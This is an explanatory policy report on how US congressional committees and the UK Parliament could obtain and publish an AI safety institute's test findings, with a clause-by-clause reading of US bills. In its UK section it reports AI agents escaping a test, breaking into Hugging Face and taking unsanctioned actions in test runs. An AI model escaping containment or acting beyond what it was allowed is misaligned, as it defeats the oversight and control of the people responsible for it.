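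House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee* (2026) reports that Lofgren has promised to continue the investigations she began in the minority if she becomes chair. According to House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026), she told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies on 12 November to preserve their records. She warned the private recipients that failing to do so might count as obstructing Congress, and reminded the agencies that the Federal Records Act already requires them to keep official messages, even those on personal devices.

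Senator Maria Cantwell may return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Her October principles for AI regulation call for continuous testing by the government and outside groups, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). She wants developers to disclose their models' risks, which is different from having the government publish its own findings.

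The new chairs will have many other demands to make of the Commerce Department. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of Nvidia and of Lutnick's conduct. The chairs could easily put that ahead of seeking the institute's reports, although requesting one short report would take much less work.

If an official defies a subpoena, the full House can vote to hold that person in contempt. Contempt is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it does not when the president has claimed executive privilege. The House can also sue, but this can take years. It subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel, Don McGahn, in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021 under a settlement. In an earlier dispute over a failed operation against gun smuggling, the House issued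 its subpoena in 2011, and a judge ordered the release of many of the records in 2016.

The Senate is in a weaker position in court because the statute that lets it sue over subpoenas excludes federal officials who refuse on the government's behalf. A House subpoena expires with the Congress that issued it, so one from early 2027 would lapse in January 2029, and the next House would have to reissue it.

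Because enforcement is so slow, most disputes end in a bargain. The closest precedent involves the same House committee and department. In October 2015 the Science Committee's Republican chair, Lamar Smith, subpoenaed the Commerce Department's climate agency for records behind a study of global warming. The agency pointed Smith to its data and methods but refused to hand over the scientists' emails. He narrowed the demand in December and got some emails from other staff, and the House never voted on contempt. The case suggests that an agency will resist a demand for its scientists' discussions more than one for their results, although the climate data, unlike the institute's scores, were already public.

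### From a committee's files to the public

Officials often offer a committee access on terms that prevent publication, such as a closed briefing or permission for staff to read a document but not copy it. A chair who accepts such terms may learn everything in the report but be unable to quote it without breaking a promise. Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to see classified material, but their staff do, and the agency usually controls the copies.

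If members decide to speak anyway, the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects them from being prosecuted or sued for what they say in the course of legislative work. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court ruled the next year that the clause protected him for this, but not for arranging for a private company to publish the papers as a book. In 1979 it ruled that the clause does not cover press releases or newsletters either. A member who wants to reveal Example-1's score would therefore be safer reading it out at a hearing or putting it in a committee report.

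The clause does not stop the House from punishing a member who breaks its rules, which forbid releasing evidence from a closed session without the committee's permission. The intelligence committees have a formal procedure, ending with a vote of the full chamber, for releasing classified information over the president's objection, but the Science Committee has no equivalent.

### A chair asks for the report on Example-1

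Suppose that the new chair of the House Science Committee wants the institute's report on Example-1, which is now on sale.

1. **The request.** In January the chair asks Lutnick and NIST for the latest version of the report, draft or final, and gives them two weeks. The attempt could stop here if the institute never wrote one. But a committee, unlike a FOIA requester, can also question the scientists about what they found.

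2. **The offer.** The department proposes a private briefing. The chair could easily accept and go no further. It would be better to ask for a copy of parts 1 to 4 and agree to read part 5 in private, because the department's reasons for secrecy are strongest for Company A's own material.

3. **The hearing.** If there is no copy by March, the chair invites NIST's director to testify in public. The director may refuse to discuss the scores, but would have to explain why the government publishes results for Chinese models and not for this one.

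4. **The subpoena.** The chair orders the department to produce the report. Lutnick could comply, hand over a redacted version or ask the president to claim privilege. He could also say that officials have classified the report, which would not entitle him to keep it from the committee but would make it much harder to publish.

5. **Enforcement.** If the president claims privilege, the House can vote for contempt and sue. The Justice Department would not prosecute, and the case might still be in court when the subpoena expires in January 2029.

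6. **The company's copy.** The institute sent Company A its draft before the model's release, so the chair can subpoena the company too. A company cannot claim executive privilege, and the Justice Department has less reason to protect it from prosecution. The government could still ask a judge to step in. It did so in 1976, when a House subcommittee subpoenaed the telephone company AT&T for letters about government wiretaps. The D.C. Circuit told the two sides to negotiate, and they settled after about two years.

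7. **The release.** Once the committee has the report, it can print it with the record of a hearing. It could also decide that a private warning to Company A is enough, and a member of the public would have no right to appeal.

The sixth step is the best option if a president is determined to keep the report secret, because developers depend on Congress for the laws that will govern them and would not want to be held in contempt. But a developer that receives a subpoena for its copy of a draft may ask the institute to stop sending drafts, or may stop supplying models. The chair could reduce that risk by publishing the scores and a general account of the safeguard weakness, and leaving out everything Company A wrote.

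## What Parliament can obtain, and the promised UK statute

A parliamentary committee can ask for the institute's report on Example-1, but it has almost no way to make the government hand it over. The House of Commons can vote to require the government to release it, but a government with a majority can usually defeat such a vote. Ministers have told Parliament a fair amount about how the institute works but very little about what it found in any particular model.

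The government also promised in 2024 to establish the institute in law. It does not appear to have introduced a bill, and its public descriptions of the plan did not include a duty to publish findings.

| Tool | Who can use it | If the government refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Written question | Any MP or peer who is not a minister | The member can ask again |
| Committee request | A select committee | The committee can complain to the House |
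| Vote for papers | A majority of the Commons | The House can find ministers in contempt |
| Audit | The head of the National Audit Office | The auditor has a legal right to the documents |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | Its nine members | A minister can lawfully keep some material back |

### Questions to ministers

Ministers usually answer a written question within a week or two. Under the Ministerial Code, they should refuse information only when disclosure would be against the public interest. No court or commissioner checks how they apply that test, and the Speaker does not judge whether an answer is good enough.

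The answers about testing mostly give totals. In October 2025 Narayan, the AI minister, told an MP that the institute had tested over 30 models and that AI capabilities had clearly risen over the previous 18 months. The following April he again gave the total as "over 30", although the institute had kept testing new models. The figure is too vague to show even how much testing it did in those six months.

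In March 2026 an MP asked how the institute received information about incidents involving autonomous systems in critical infrastructure. Narayan said the institute had found a "large number" of vulnerabilities, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed before release. He did not describe any formal reporting system, give the number of vulnerabilities, name the models, or say whether the companies had left other weaknesses unfixed.

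Ministers are more forthcoming when the information reflects well on the institute. In January Narayan declined to give a "running commentary" on which models it was testing. But on 16 June a minister in the House of Lords volunteered that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable before their release. Anthropic had already released both models by then, which may explain the difference. The minister said the institute had used its access to identify risks, but did not say what they were.

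An MP could get further by asking how many evaluation reports on individual models the institute has finished and how many it has published, since neither number would reveal anything about a company's product. An MP who wants Example-1's score should also send the question to the Cabinet Office as a freedom-of-information request, because the Information Commissioner can overturn a refusal but has no power over parliamentary answers.

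### The power to call for people and papers

Select committees are groups of backbench members who examine a department or a subject. The House gives them the power to send for "persons, papers and records". For example, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, lists powers to require documents and examine witnesses.

This power is much weaker against the government than it sounds. A committee cannot order a member of either House to attend, and ministers are nearly always members. By long practice, it also cannot order papers from a department headed by a Secretary of State, as DSIT was. The Cabinet Office is not usually headed by a Secretary of State, so the institute's move there may have removed that obstacle. But a minister could still refuse, and the committee would then need the support of a House in which the government normally has a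 majority.

Committees can question officials, and the Cabinet Office's guidance, the Osmotherly Rules, starts from a presumption that departments will agree to committees' requests for information. But the guidance also requires officials to give evidence on behalf of ministers and under their directions, so the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, could not decide alone to tell a committee that Example-1 solved 31 of 50 tasks. Parliament has never approved the guidance, so a committee need not accept it as a reason not to answer, but a civil servant who ignores it risks trouble at work.

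If a witness refuses to cooperate, the committee can report the matter to the House, which can find the witness in contempt. The House has not fined anyone since 1666 or imprisoned anyone since 1880. In 2018 Dominic Cummings, who had run the Vote Leave campaign, refused to appear before a committee investigating disinformation, even after the House ordered him to. MPs formally admonished him in April 2019, and in July he became the Prime Minister's most senior adviser. In 2022 a Commons committee proposed making it a crime to refuse a summons, but Parliament has not done so.

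The power works better against private people and companies in Britain. In November 2018 the same committee wanted internal Facebook documents that Six4Three, a small American software firm, had obtained through a lawsuit in California. A judge there had sealed them. When the firm's founder visited London, the committee had an officer of the House escort him to Parliament, where he was warned that he could be fined or imprisoned. He handed over the documents, and the committee published about 250 pages in December.

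A committee could try the same with a developer's copy of an institute report. Google DeepMind is the obvious candidate because its headquarters are in London. OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices, but a committee cannot compel executives who stay in the United States. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to appear before the disinformation inquiry and suffered no penalty. A developer might also respond by no longer supplying models to the institute, as it might after a congressional subpoena.

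### What committees have learned about the institute

Committees have been most successful at getting ministers and officials to explain their policies. On 8 February 2024 the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, wrote to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about the institute's approach to evaluations. The committee published the letter 13 days later as *Correspondence from the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

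At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies agreed to give the institute access to their models for testing before release, but the institute was unable to test some developers' models, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The following May, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) called on the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to report the developer's reasons, according to the committee's press notice on Wired-Gov.

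The committee's request was modest, because a list of refusals would contain no test results, and a company that had withheld its model from the institute would have little reason to complain that the institute was revealing the model's weaknesses. The Labour government elected in July 2024 replied to the committee in January 2025. SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) describes promises of legislation but does not mention the proposal to name developers. The government does not appear to have published such a list since.

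In 2026 MPs had trouble even arranging a meeting with the institute. The Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet it for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. Nearly two months later, the institute offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. On 7 September Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, wrote to de Zoete that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for a response by 15 September and copied the letter to Narayan.

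No written reply from the institute appears to be public, but its representatives gave evidence on 13 October. According to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the renamed Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee first heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. Members then put the former employees' evidence to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and questioned the institute alongside senior officials. Byrne said afterwards that the officials had admitted the government had not decided how or when to act. The letter probably helped to secure the hearing, though by then considerable public alarm about AI also strengthened Byrne's case.

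The July reorganisation created another difficulty, because Byrne's committee formally examines the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, while the institute is in the Cabinet Office. Narayan has a post in both departments, so the committee has a way to question him, but a less helpful minister could argue that the institute's work was another committee's business.

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Narayan on 4 September about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair, Chi Onwurah, asked:

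- what the incident meant for the UK's AI safety framework;
- whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate;
- what the government had discussed with developers about containing their models, and how confident it was in their safety tests;
- whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

She wanted an answer by 18 September and said she intended to publish it. No reply appears to be public.

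Three days after her letter, both Houses received a written statement on the summer's incidents, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026). Narayan acknowledged that agents had broken through technical controls and reached real systems. He said existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented this. He promised work on incident response and cyber-security guidance, but did not say whether voluntary commitments were enough.

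The minister's statement also covered the institute's own incident, but it did not name the models involved and gave MPs less information than the institute had already published on its website. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) had reported the institute's figures a month earlier. They showed 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two.

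The most striking disclosure to a committee came on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of other committees. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he read out two passages from a four-page letter that the institute's directors had sent him the day before (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors reported evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them.

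Burnham told the committee he would publish the letter that afternoon, and the government did so. He had no legal duty to, and the committee had not known to ask for it. The passages he read out were about the general direction of AI and included no results for any named model. A Prime Minister who disliked the directors' warning could have kept the letter private, and the exemptions for policy advice would have given him a reasonable case for refusing an information request.

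### A vote for papers

The Commons can demand government papers through a "humble address", a formal request to the King that binds ministers by parliamentary convention. In November 2018 MPs used one to ask for the Attorney General's full legal advice on the Brexit withdrawal agreement. The government published a summary instead. On 4 December MPs voted by 311 to 293 that ministers were in contempt of Parliament, and the government published the advice the next day.

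Governments guard legal advice more closely than almost anything else, so MPs could in principle use the same method to obtain a test score. But Theresa May led a minority government in 2018, whereas Labour won a majority of more than 170 in 2024 and could vote down such a request. The opposition parties would also have to use one of the only 20 days in a normal session when they can choose the subject of debate to discuss the institute.

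The Commons can obtain papers even from a government with a large majority. In February 2026 it demanded those about Peter Mandelson's appointment as ambassador to Washington. The government wanted to withhold any that could harm national security or international relations, but under pressure from Labour MPs it agreed to send them to the Intelligence and Security Committee.

The same arrangement would suit the report on Example-1. A motion could require the government to publish the scores and a general account of the tests, and to send the Intelligence and Security Committee the chemistry methods and any safeguard weakness the company had not yet fixed. It could leave out Company A's own material. Labour MPs might find that easier to support than a demand for everything.

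If the government refuses a demand the Commons has voted for, only MPs can enforce it, because judges leave the House to deal with its own orders. In September 2019 the Commons demanded advisers' private messages about the suspension of Parliament. Boris Johnson's government refused to hand them over, and the House never held ministers in contempt for it.

### Auditors and the intelligence committee

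The National Audit Office (NAO) examines whether departments spend money well. Since 1983 its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, has had a statutory right to see any document reasonably needed for such an examination. The Cabinet Office could not withhold a report on Example-1 from the auditors just because Company A considered it confidential.

MPs cannot order the NAO to investigate, though its head must take account of proposals from the Commons Public Accounts Committee. Recent spending gives the NAO a good reason to look at the institute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says the Budget provided another £500 million for projects including frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services.

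An audit would be a good way to find out how many models the institute has tested, what the tests cost and how often developers fix the problems it finds, but not to get the score for a single model. The NAO cannot question the merits of a policy, so it could not rule that voluntary testing was a mistake. It also checks the facts in a report with the department before publication, so officials can object to sensitive details.

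The Intelligence and Security Committee can handle secret findings. Its nine members, drawn from both Houses, oversee MI5, MI6 and GCHQ under a 2013 act, as well as other security work listed in an agreement with the Prime Minister. The institute's work does not appear to be on that list, but members could ask GCHQ about any testing it had done with the institute.

Ministers can withhold some sensitive information even from this committee. The Prime Minister sees its reports before publication and can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but the public could not read it until July 2020. The committee is therefore useful for checking whether ministers have a real security reason for keeping a finding secret, but it may not be able to disclose the finding.

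### The promise of a statute

In the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation, the new Labour government promised to seek "appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list a specific bill. That November, Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the government would make companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers.

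The government repeated its main promises in its January 2025 reply to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. According to SCL, the government agreed that the UK needed AI-specific legislation and said it would shortly consult on binding rules for the companies. It also said it would put the institute on a statutory footing to strengthen its voluntary work with developers. No consultation appears to have followed.

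Six months later, ministers did not repeat the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point where people use them. That did not answer the question, because AISI tests models before anyone has decided how to use them. When a peer asked in October about binding regulatory functions for AISI, Baroness Lloyd replied by describing the institute's commitment to scientific research.

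Narayan told Parliament in evidence on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, but he defended the voluntary system. eWEEK reported in August that he had pointed to the institute's access to recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. On 23 September, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

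In October, Narayan used firmer language, promising in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) to "legislate wherever necessary". The Cabinet Office's accompanying announcement, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), included only one bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government said it would explore using that bill and related rules to deal with AI incidents and near misses. The officials' admission to Byrne's committee came the next day.

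The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would mainly protect essential services such as hospitals and energy suppliers. It would also cover data centres and firms that manage other organisations' IT, and would require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. A new rule on AI incidents could give the government more information from companies, but it would not require the institute to publish its own conclusions about their models.

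*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of legal powers to access models, check companies' safety claims independently and stop a release. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when the government and a company disagree about safety.

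The ten gaps do not include the institute's freedom to keep its findings private, so Parliament could fill them all and the public could still see no test results. Many backbench proposals could also become law without any results being published. In a Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer called for statutory principles such as transparency and accountability, and for responsible AI officers in businesses, but these measures would mostly place obligations on companies.

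Burnham's four principles of 30 November also include transparency. He wants developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public know about the risks. He has asked companies to do this and hopes for an international agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The institute will publish proposed standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, but these will cover future conduct, and the government has not promised to release past test reports with them.

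By convention, the government should respond to *Guardrails for growth* within two months, by 18 January, but it may be late. The Joint Committee on Human Rights published a report on AI on 14 September and had received no response three days after the same two-month limit passed.

### How a statute could make requests harder

Putting the institute on a statutory footing would not necessarily give the public more information. An act could create the institute, define its work and require an annual report to Parliament, as many acts do for public bodies, but that report need not include any particular model's score. If the act also had a confidentiality clause, someone requesting that score could be less likely to get it than they are now.

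The reason is section 44 of the Freedom of Information Act, which gives an absolute exemption to anything another law forbids officials to release. One such law, section 393 of the Communications Act 2003, generally makes it a crime for Ofcom, the communications regulator, to disclose information it used its powers to obtain about a particular business, unless the business consents.

Ofcom may disclose such information if that helps it do its job. But in 2011 the Upper Tribunal held that the Information Commissioner could not review Ofcom's refusal to disclose when handling a freedom-of-information complaint. A similar clause for the institute would leave publication to its judgement, much as now, and would remove the requester's best means of challenging a refusal.

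How much the clause took away would depend on its wording. If it covered only information "obtained from" a developer, a requester could still argue that the institute produced Example-1's score itself. The broader restriction in the Enterprise Act 2002 covers business information that has "come to" a public authority in connection with its functions, and Company A could argue more easily that a test result fits that description. A ban on disclosing any information "relating to" a developer's model would almost certainly cover both the score and the safeguard weakness.

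Kyle's plan for an arm's-length body could also have left the institute outside the Freedom of Information Act. The Act covers government departments automatically, but Parliament or ministers have to add most new public bodies to its list. When Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022 to fund ambitious science, the government left it off, arguing that requests would burden a small organisation. The government could make the same argument for an institute with just over a hundred technical experts.

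If the new institute were on the list, requesters would benefit because the ministerial veto covers government departments and would not apply to a separate body unless ministers extended it. But any scores the institute sent to the Cabinet Office would then come from "any other person", so the Cabinet Office could more easily claim the section 41 exemption. Requesters would do better to ask the institute itself, because it could not claim to have obtained its own scores from someone else.

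## Bills to put the US institute into law, read clause by clause

Congress has never passed a law establishing the US institute. In 2026 members proposed one in three bills and a discussion draft. None would require the institute to publish what it finds about a named model. H.R. 9363, which has progressed furthest, would leave publication to the institute's director and give officials a new ground for refusing FOIA requests.

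Two similar bills won committee approval in 2024, but neither became law. The House Science Committee approved a bill to create a centre for evaluating AI, as Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* reported. The Senate Commerce Committee approved another such bill by voice vote, according to MeriTalk.

### Five questions for any bill

Bills like these can run to dozens of pages, mostly about duties, hiring and money. Readers can use five questions to find the clauses that determine whether the public sees a test result.

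1. Must the institute publish its findings, or may it? A bill that says only "may publish" changes little, because the institute can already publish when officials let it.
2. Who decides? It could be the institute's director, the head of NIST or the Commerce Secretary. It also matters who can dismiss that person.
3. Does the developer's consent matter? A company might get a veto over its own material only, or over anything the institute learns by testing its model.
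4. Does the bill create a new FOIA exemption? It does if it refers to "section 552(b)(3)", which is Exemption 3, for records that another statute protects.
5. What must the institute or its department report to Congress? An annual report helps only if it has to include findings and the public can read it.

All five answers are worth checking because one can cancel another. For example, a bill could order the institute to publish every evaluation but let the developer block publication by withholding consent.

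### Publication under the AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, in the U.S. House on 18 June. Nine days earlier, The Wall Street Journal had reported that officials had told the institute to pause its public reports. The bill would set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST. By August it had seven cosponsors, five Republicans and two Democrats, according to PRIA's bill-tracking page, *AI Security and Innovation Act*.

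The committee later replaced the whole text with an *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), so the clause numbers below are from that version.

The bill would require the director to test AI systems but would leave publication of the results to the director's discretion. Under clause (c)(1)(C), the director "shall" evaluate advanced AI systems developed in the United States and in hostile countries. Under clause (c)(6), headed "Optional publication" and numbered (c)(5) in the June text, the director "may" make any of these evaluations public "as the Director determines appropriate".

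The paragraph just before clause (c)(6) says that, within 180 days, officials "shall publish" a definition of the AI systems the bill covers. Clause (c)(6) is worded differently, and a judge would probably treat the difference as deliberate, so nobody could use the clause to force the institute to publish an evaluation.

The bill's cross-references also leave a gap. The power to publish covers evaluations under (c)(1)(C), but the testing agreements with developers come under (c)(1)(B). An official who wanted to withhold a result could argue that the power doesn't cover tests done under an agreement. That argument is weak, because the institute has published results for years without any statutory power, and another clause of the bill sets rules for publications about evaluations under all of (c)(1).

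The institute's director would decide whether to publish. The director would have to consult the White House science office, several departments and the intelligence agencies about the duties in (c)(1), but not about the power to publish. On paper, a director who wanted to publish would have a good answer to an instruction like the one in June, because Congress would have given the decision to the director and not to the White House.

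In practice it would offer little protection. The Commerce Secretary appoints the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. Lawyers disagree about how far a president can control a decision that Congress has given to a particular official, but a director who could be dismissed immediately is unlikely to test the limits of that control.

Clause (f)(2) requires the institute's publications to go through the same internal review as those of NIST's laboratories, as far as the director finds this practicable. Scientific review could help to prevent political editing of published reports, but it would not affect a report that the director decides to withhold.

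### Whether the confidentiality clause covers test scores

Clause (e) would exempt from FOIA "any information shared with or provided to the Director by a covered entity" for the institute's work. No one could make that information public without the company's consent. A covered entity is an organisation with a demonstrated ability to develop or evaluate the AI systems in question, so the term includes outside testing firms as well as developers.

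This is much broader than Exemption 4, because NIST would not have to show that the information is commercial or confidential, or that its release would cause harm. Read literally, it would even cover a press release that Company A emailed to the institute.

The wording leaves room for argument about the institute's own scores. A requester would start with the word "by" and use the argument from the 1969 hearing-aid case to say that Company A provided access to Example-1 but the institute produced the score.

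The power to publish supports that reading. Congress would hardly let the director publish evaluations of American models "as the Director determines appropriate" if each one also needed the developer's permission. Obernolte's view that the institute's evaluations are essential for regulators also supports it. Clause (e) forbids any government to use the protected information to regulate the company that supplied it, so if the clause covered scores, regulators could not use the evaluations he wants them to have.

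NIST or a developer could reply that a model is information, so all its output during a test comes from the company. They could add that the power to publish would still have a purpose, because the institute could use it to publish findings on Chinese models that anyone can download.

The requester has the better argument about scores. The answer is less clear for transcripts, because they reproduce the supplied model's output, and a judge might well treat them as something the company had shared. Clause (e) would probably not cover most of a testing agreement, because the two sides negotiate its terms, but it would cover a list of upcoming models that the company attached.

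If a court in a FOIA case read the clause broadly and counted scores as information from the developer, the institute itself could not publish them without the developer's consent. Under that reading, it would have needed permission from Anthropic and OpenAI to publish its 2024 reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. At present, only the terms of a testing agreement or the laws on business secrets could let a company block publication.

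Clause (e) also creates a problem when the institute uses outside testers. Suppose the institute pays a firm to run the hacking tasks on Example-1 and the firm sends back the score. The firm is a covered entity and has "provided" the result to the director, so the score would fall within clause (e), and its publication would depend on the firm's consent rather than Company A's. An administration that wanted fewer disclosures could contract out more of the testing.

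The protection might not last, because the whole section would expire five years after becoming law and no clause preserves the exemption for records the institute already holds. PRIA also reads the confidentiality protection as ending then. NIST would have to rely on Exemption 4 again for material by then several years old. But Congress could easily extend the section before it expired.

### What Congress would receive

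Clause (i), numbered (h) in the June text, requires an annual report to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee within 90 days of the president's budget. The report must set out the institute's budget, its consultations with other agencies, its goals and any staff shortages. It must also compare American AI systems with those of hostile countries and describe new capabilities that could affect national or economic security.

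The comparison and the section on new capabilities would have to draw on test results, but the bill does not require the report to include those results, the names of the models or even the number of completed evaluations. A report stating that "several leading American models can now take over a simulated company network" would satisfy it. The Commerce Secretary, who would send the report, could classify parts of it, and the bill does not require a public version.

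Committees would keep their existing powers to ask for more. Clause (e) forbids making company information public, which is different from giving it to a committee in private.

### In committee and since

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June. Some of the changes in the substitute text went further than the "conforming and technical changes" described in the committee's *Full Committee Markup*, the official list of that day's votes.

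The June text required the institute to publish standards, guidelines and best practices after consulting developers. The substitute dropped this duty and instead has the institute support NIST's laboratories in developing them. The old wording would not have made any test results public, so the change does not affect the sample report. But apart from the definition of covered systems, these documents were all the bill required the institute to publish.

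The substitute also narrowed clause (e) slightly by removing a separate mention of developers. This should make no difference, because a company that develops one of these systems is a covered entity anyway. The substitute renumbered the power to publish but kept its wording.

Members offered seven amendments to the substitute, none about publishing findings. The committee passed three by voice vote, adding work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers, and on AI systems that do AI research. Sponsors withdrew the other four. One of these, Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), was mainly about child safety but would also have added "model misalignment" and "model sabotage" to the threats the institute works on. Its only change to the publication clause was to a cross-reference.

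The committee therefore never voted on a duty to publish, even though the Journal had reported the halt 16 days earlier. The unanimous vote shows that members support having an institute, but not what they think about keeping its findings private.

The argument in committee was about money. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, which Obernolte called "insufficient". He proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap of 15 specially paid technical experts. Roll Call reported that the chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Whatever amount the bill authorises, Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

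The full House had not voted on the bill by late August, and does not appear to have done so since.

Sponsors often try to attach a stalled bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes nearly every year. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions available in mid-October, one from the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. Neither version appears to include a clause establishing the institute.

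Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor of H.R. 9363, filed an amendment to the House version of the defence bill. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would have the Pentagon consult the institute's head about a trial programme for highly secure data centres. It refers to the institute as an existing body but would not put it into law. Negotiators could still add a clause to the final defence bill putting the institute into law, but time is short because the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again.

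### The other three proposals

The Senate's bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), would give companies the most control. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, introduced it with two colleagues on 26 February 2026. The centre's stated mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems.

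The bill says NIST's director "may" publish "aggregated, deidentified information", which would presumably leave out the model's name. It does not expressly forbid publishing results that name a model, but an official could argue that Congress mentioned only deidentified information because it wanted only that released.

The bill's FOIA exemption covers "any confidential content, as deemed confidential by the contributing private sector person". The company would therefore decide what is confidential, leaving a judge little to review. The sentence also doesn't say that the company must have supplied the content, so a developer that had contributed a model could try to "deem" the institute's score confidential. The better reading is that the exemption covers only what companies contribute, because the next sentence refers to "voluntarily provided" content, but the wording leaves room to dispute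 this.

That sentence gives only the company and the centre access to a developer's material. Taken literally, it would exclude the other agencies that now join the institute's tests, and officials might also cite it to refuse a congressional committee access. The accompanying annual report to Congress would summarise what members of an advisory consortium had contributed, but would not cover tests.

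S. 3952 was still waiting for a committee vote in early September, according to PRIA's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Its wording still matters because Cantwell may chair the Senate Commerce Committee from January, and a new version of the bill could start from this text.

Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) on 4 June. Section 102 would establish the institute. Its confidentiality clause is nearly the same as H.R. 9363's, with a FOIA exemption and a consent rule for information that companies provide. But the draft has no clause allowing the director to publish evaluations, so a requester would lose one of the best arguments for treating scores differently from company material.

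The draft would require the institute to publish "periodic reports summarizing aggregate audit and assessment findings". Because the findings would be aggregated, a report might show that four out of ten developers had weak safeguards without naming them. The findings would come from private auditors licensed by the institute to check developers, not from the institute's own tests. The director could redact the reports to protect trade secrets, national security and public safety, and "periodic" sets no deadline.

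The sponsors have since split up the draft. The part on the institute resembles H.R. 9363, and the rules for developers went into a separate bill in July, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (H.R. 8516, April 2026) has no clause on publishing findings and no FOIA exemption. It would stop governments from using information from companies to regulate them, but would not stop anyone from disclosing that information. The annual report to Congress would cover only budget and goals. Even testing would be optional, since the bill says the centre's work "may include" evaluations.

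Of these bills, only Lieu's would require the institute to follow federal policies on scientific integrity, which come from a 2007 law meant partly to prevent the suppression of government scientists' findings. Staff, companies and members of the public could report violations anonymously. A NIST scientist could use this to complain that officials had blocked a finished report on an American model. The complaint would not force the report's release, but it would create a record of the decision that an inspector general or a committee could follow up.

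| | H.R. 9363 | S. 3952 | Great American AI Act draft, section 102 | H.R. 8516 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must findings be public? | No, the director may publish them | No, but anonymous totals may come out | No, except summaries of private audits | No clause |
| Who decides? | Institute's director | NIST's director | Institute's director | NIST's director, by default |
| Does consent matter? | Yes, for information from companies | The company decides what is confidential | Yes, for information from companies | No clause |
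| New FOIA exemption? | Yes | Yes, and the widest | Yes | No |
| Report to Congress | Budget, goals, foreign comparison, new capabilities | Consortium's contributions | As H.R. 9363, plus industry trends | Budget and goals |
| Funding | $20 million a year, 2027–2032 | No sum named | $100 million a year, 2027–2029 | $10 million for 2027 |
| Expires after | 5 years | No expiry | 3 years | 6 years |
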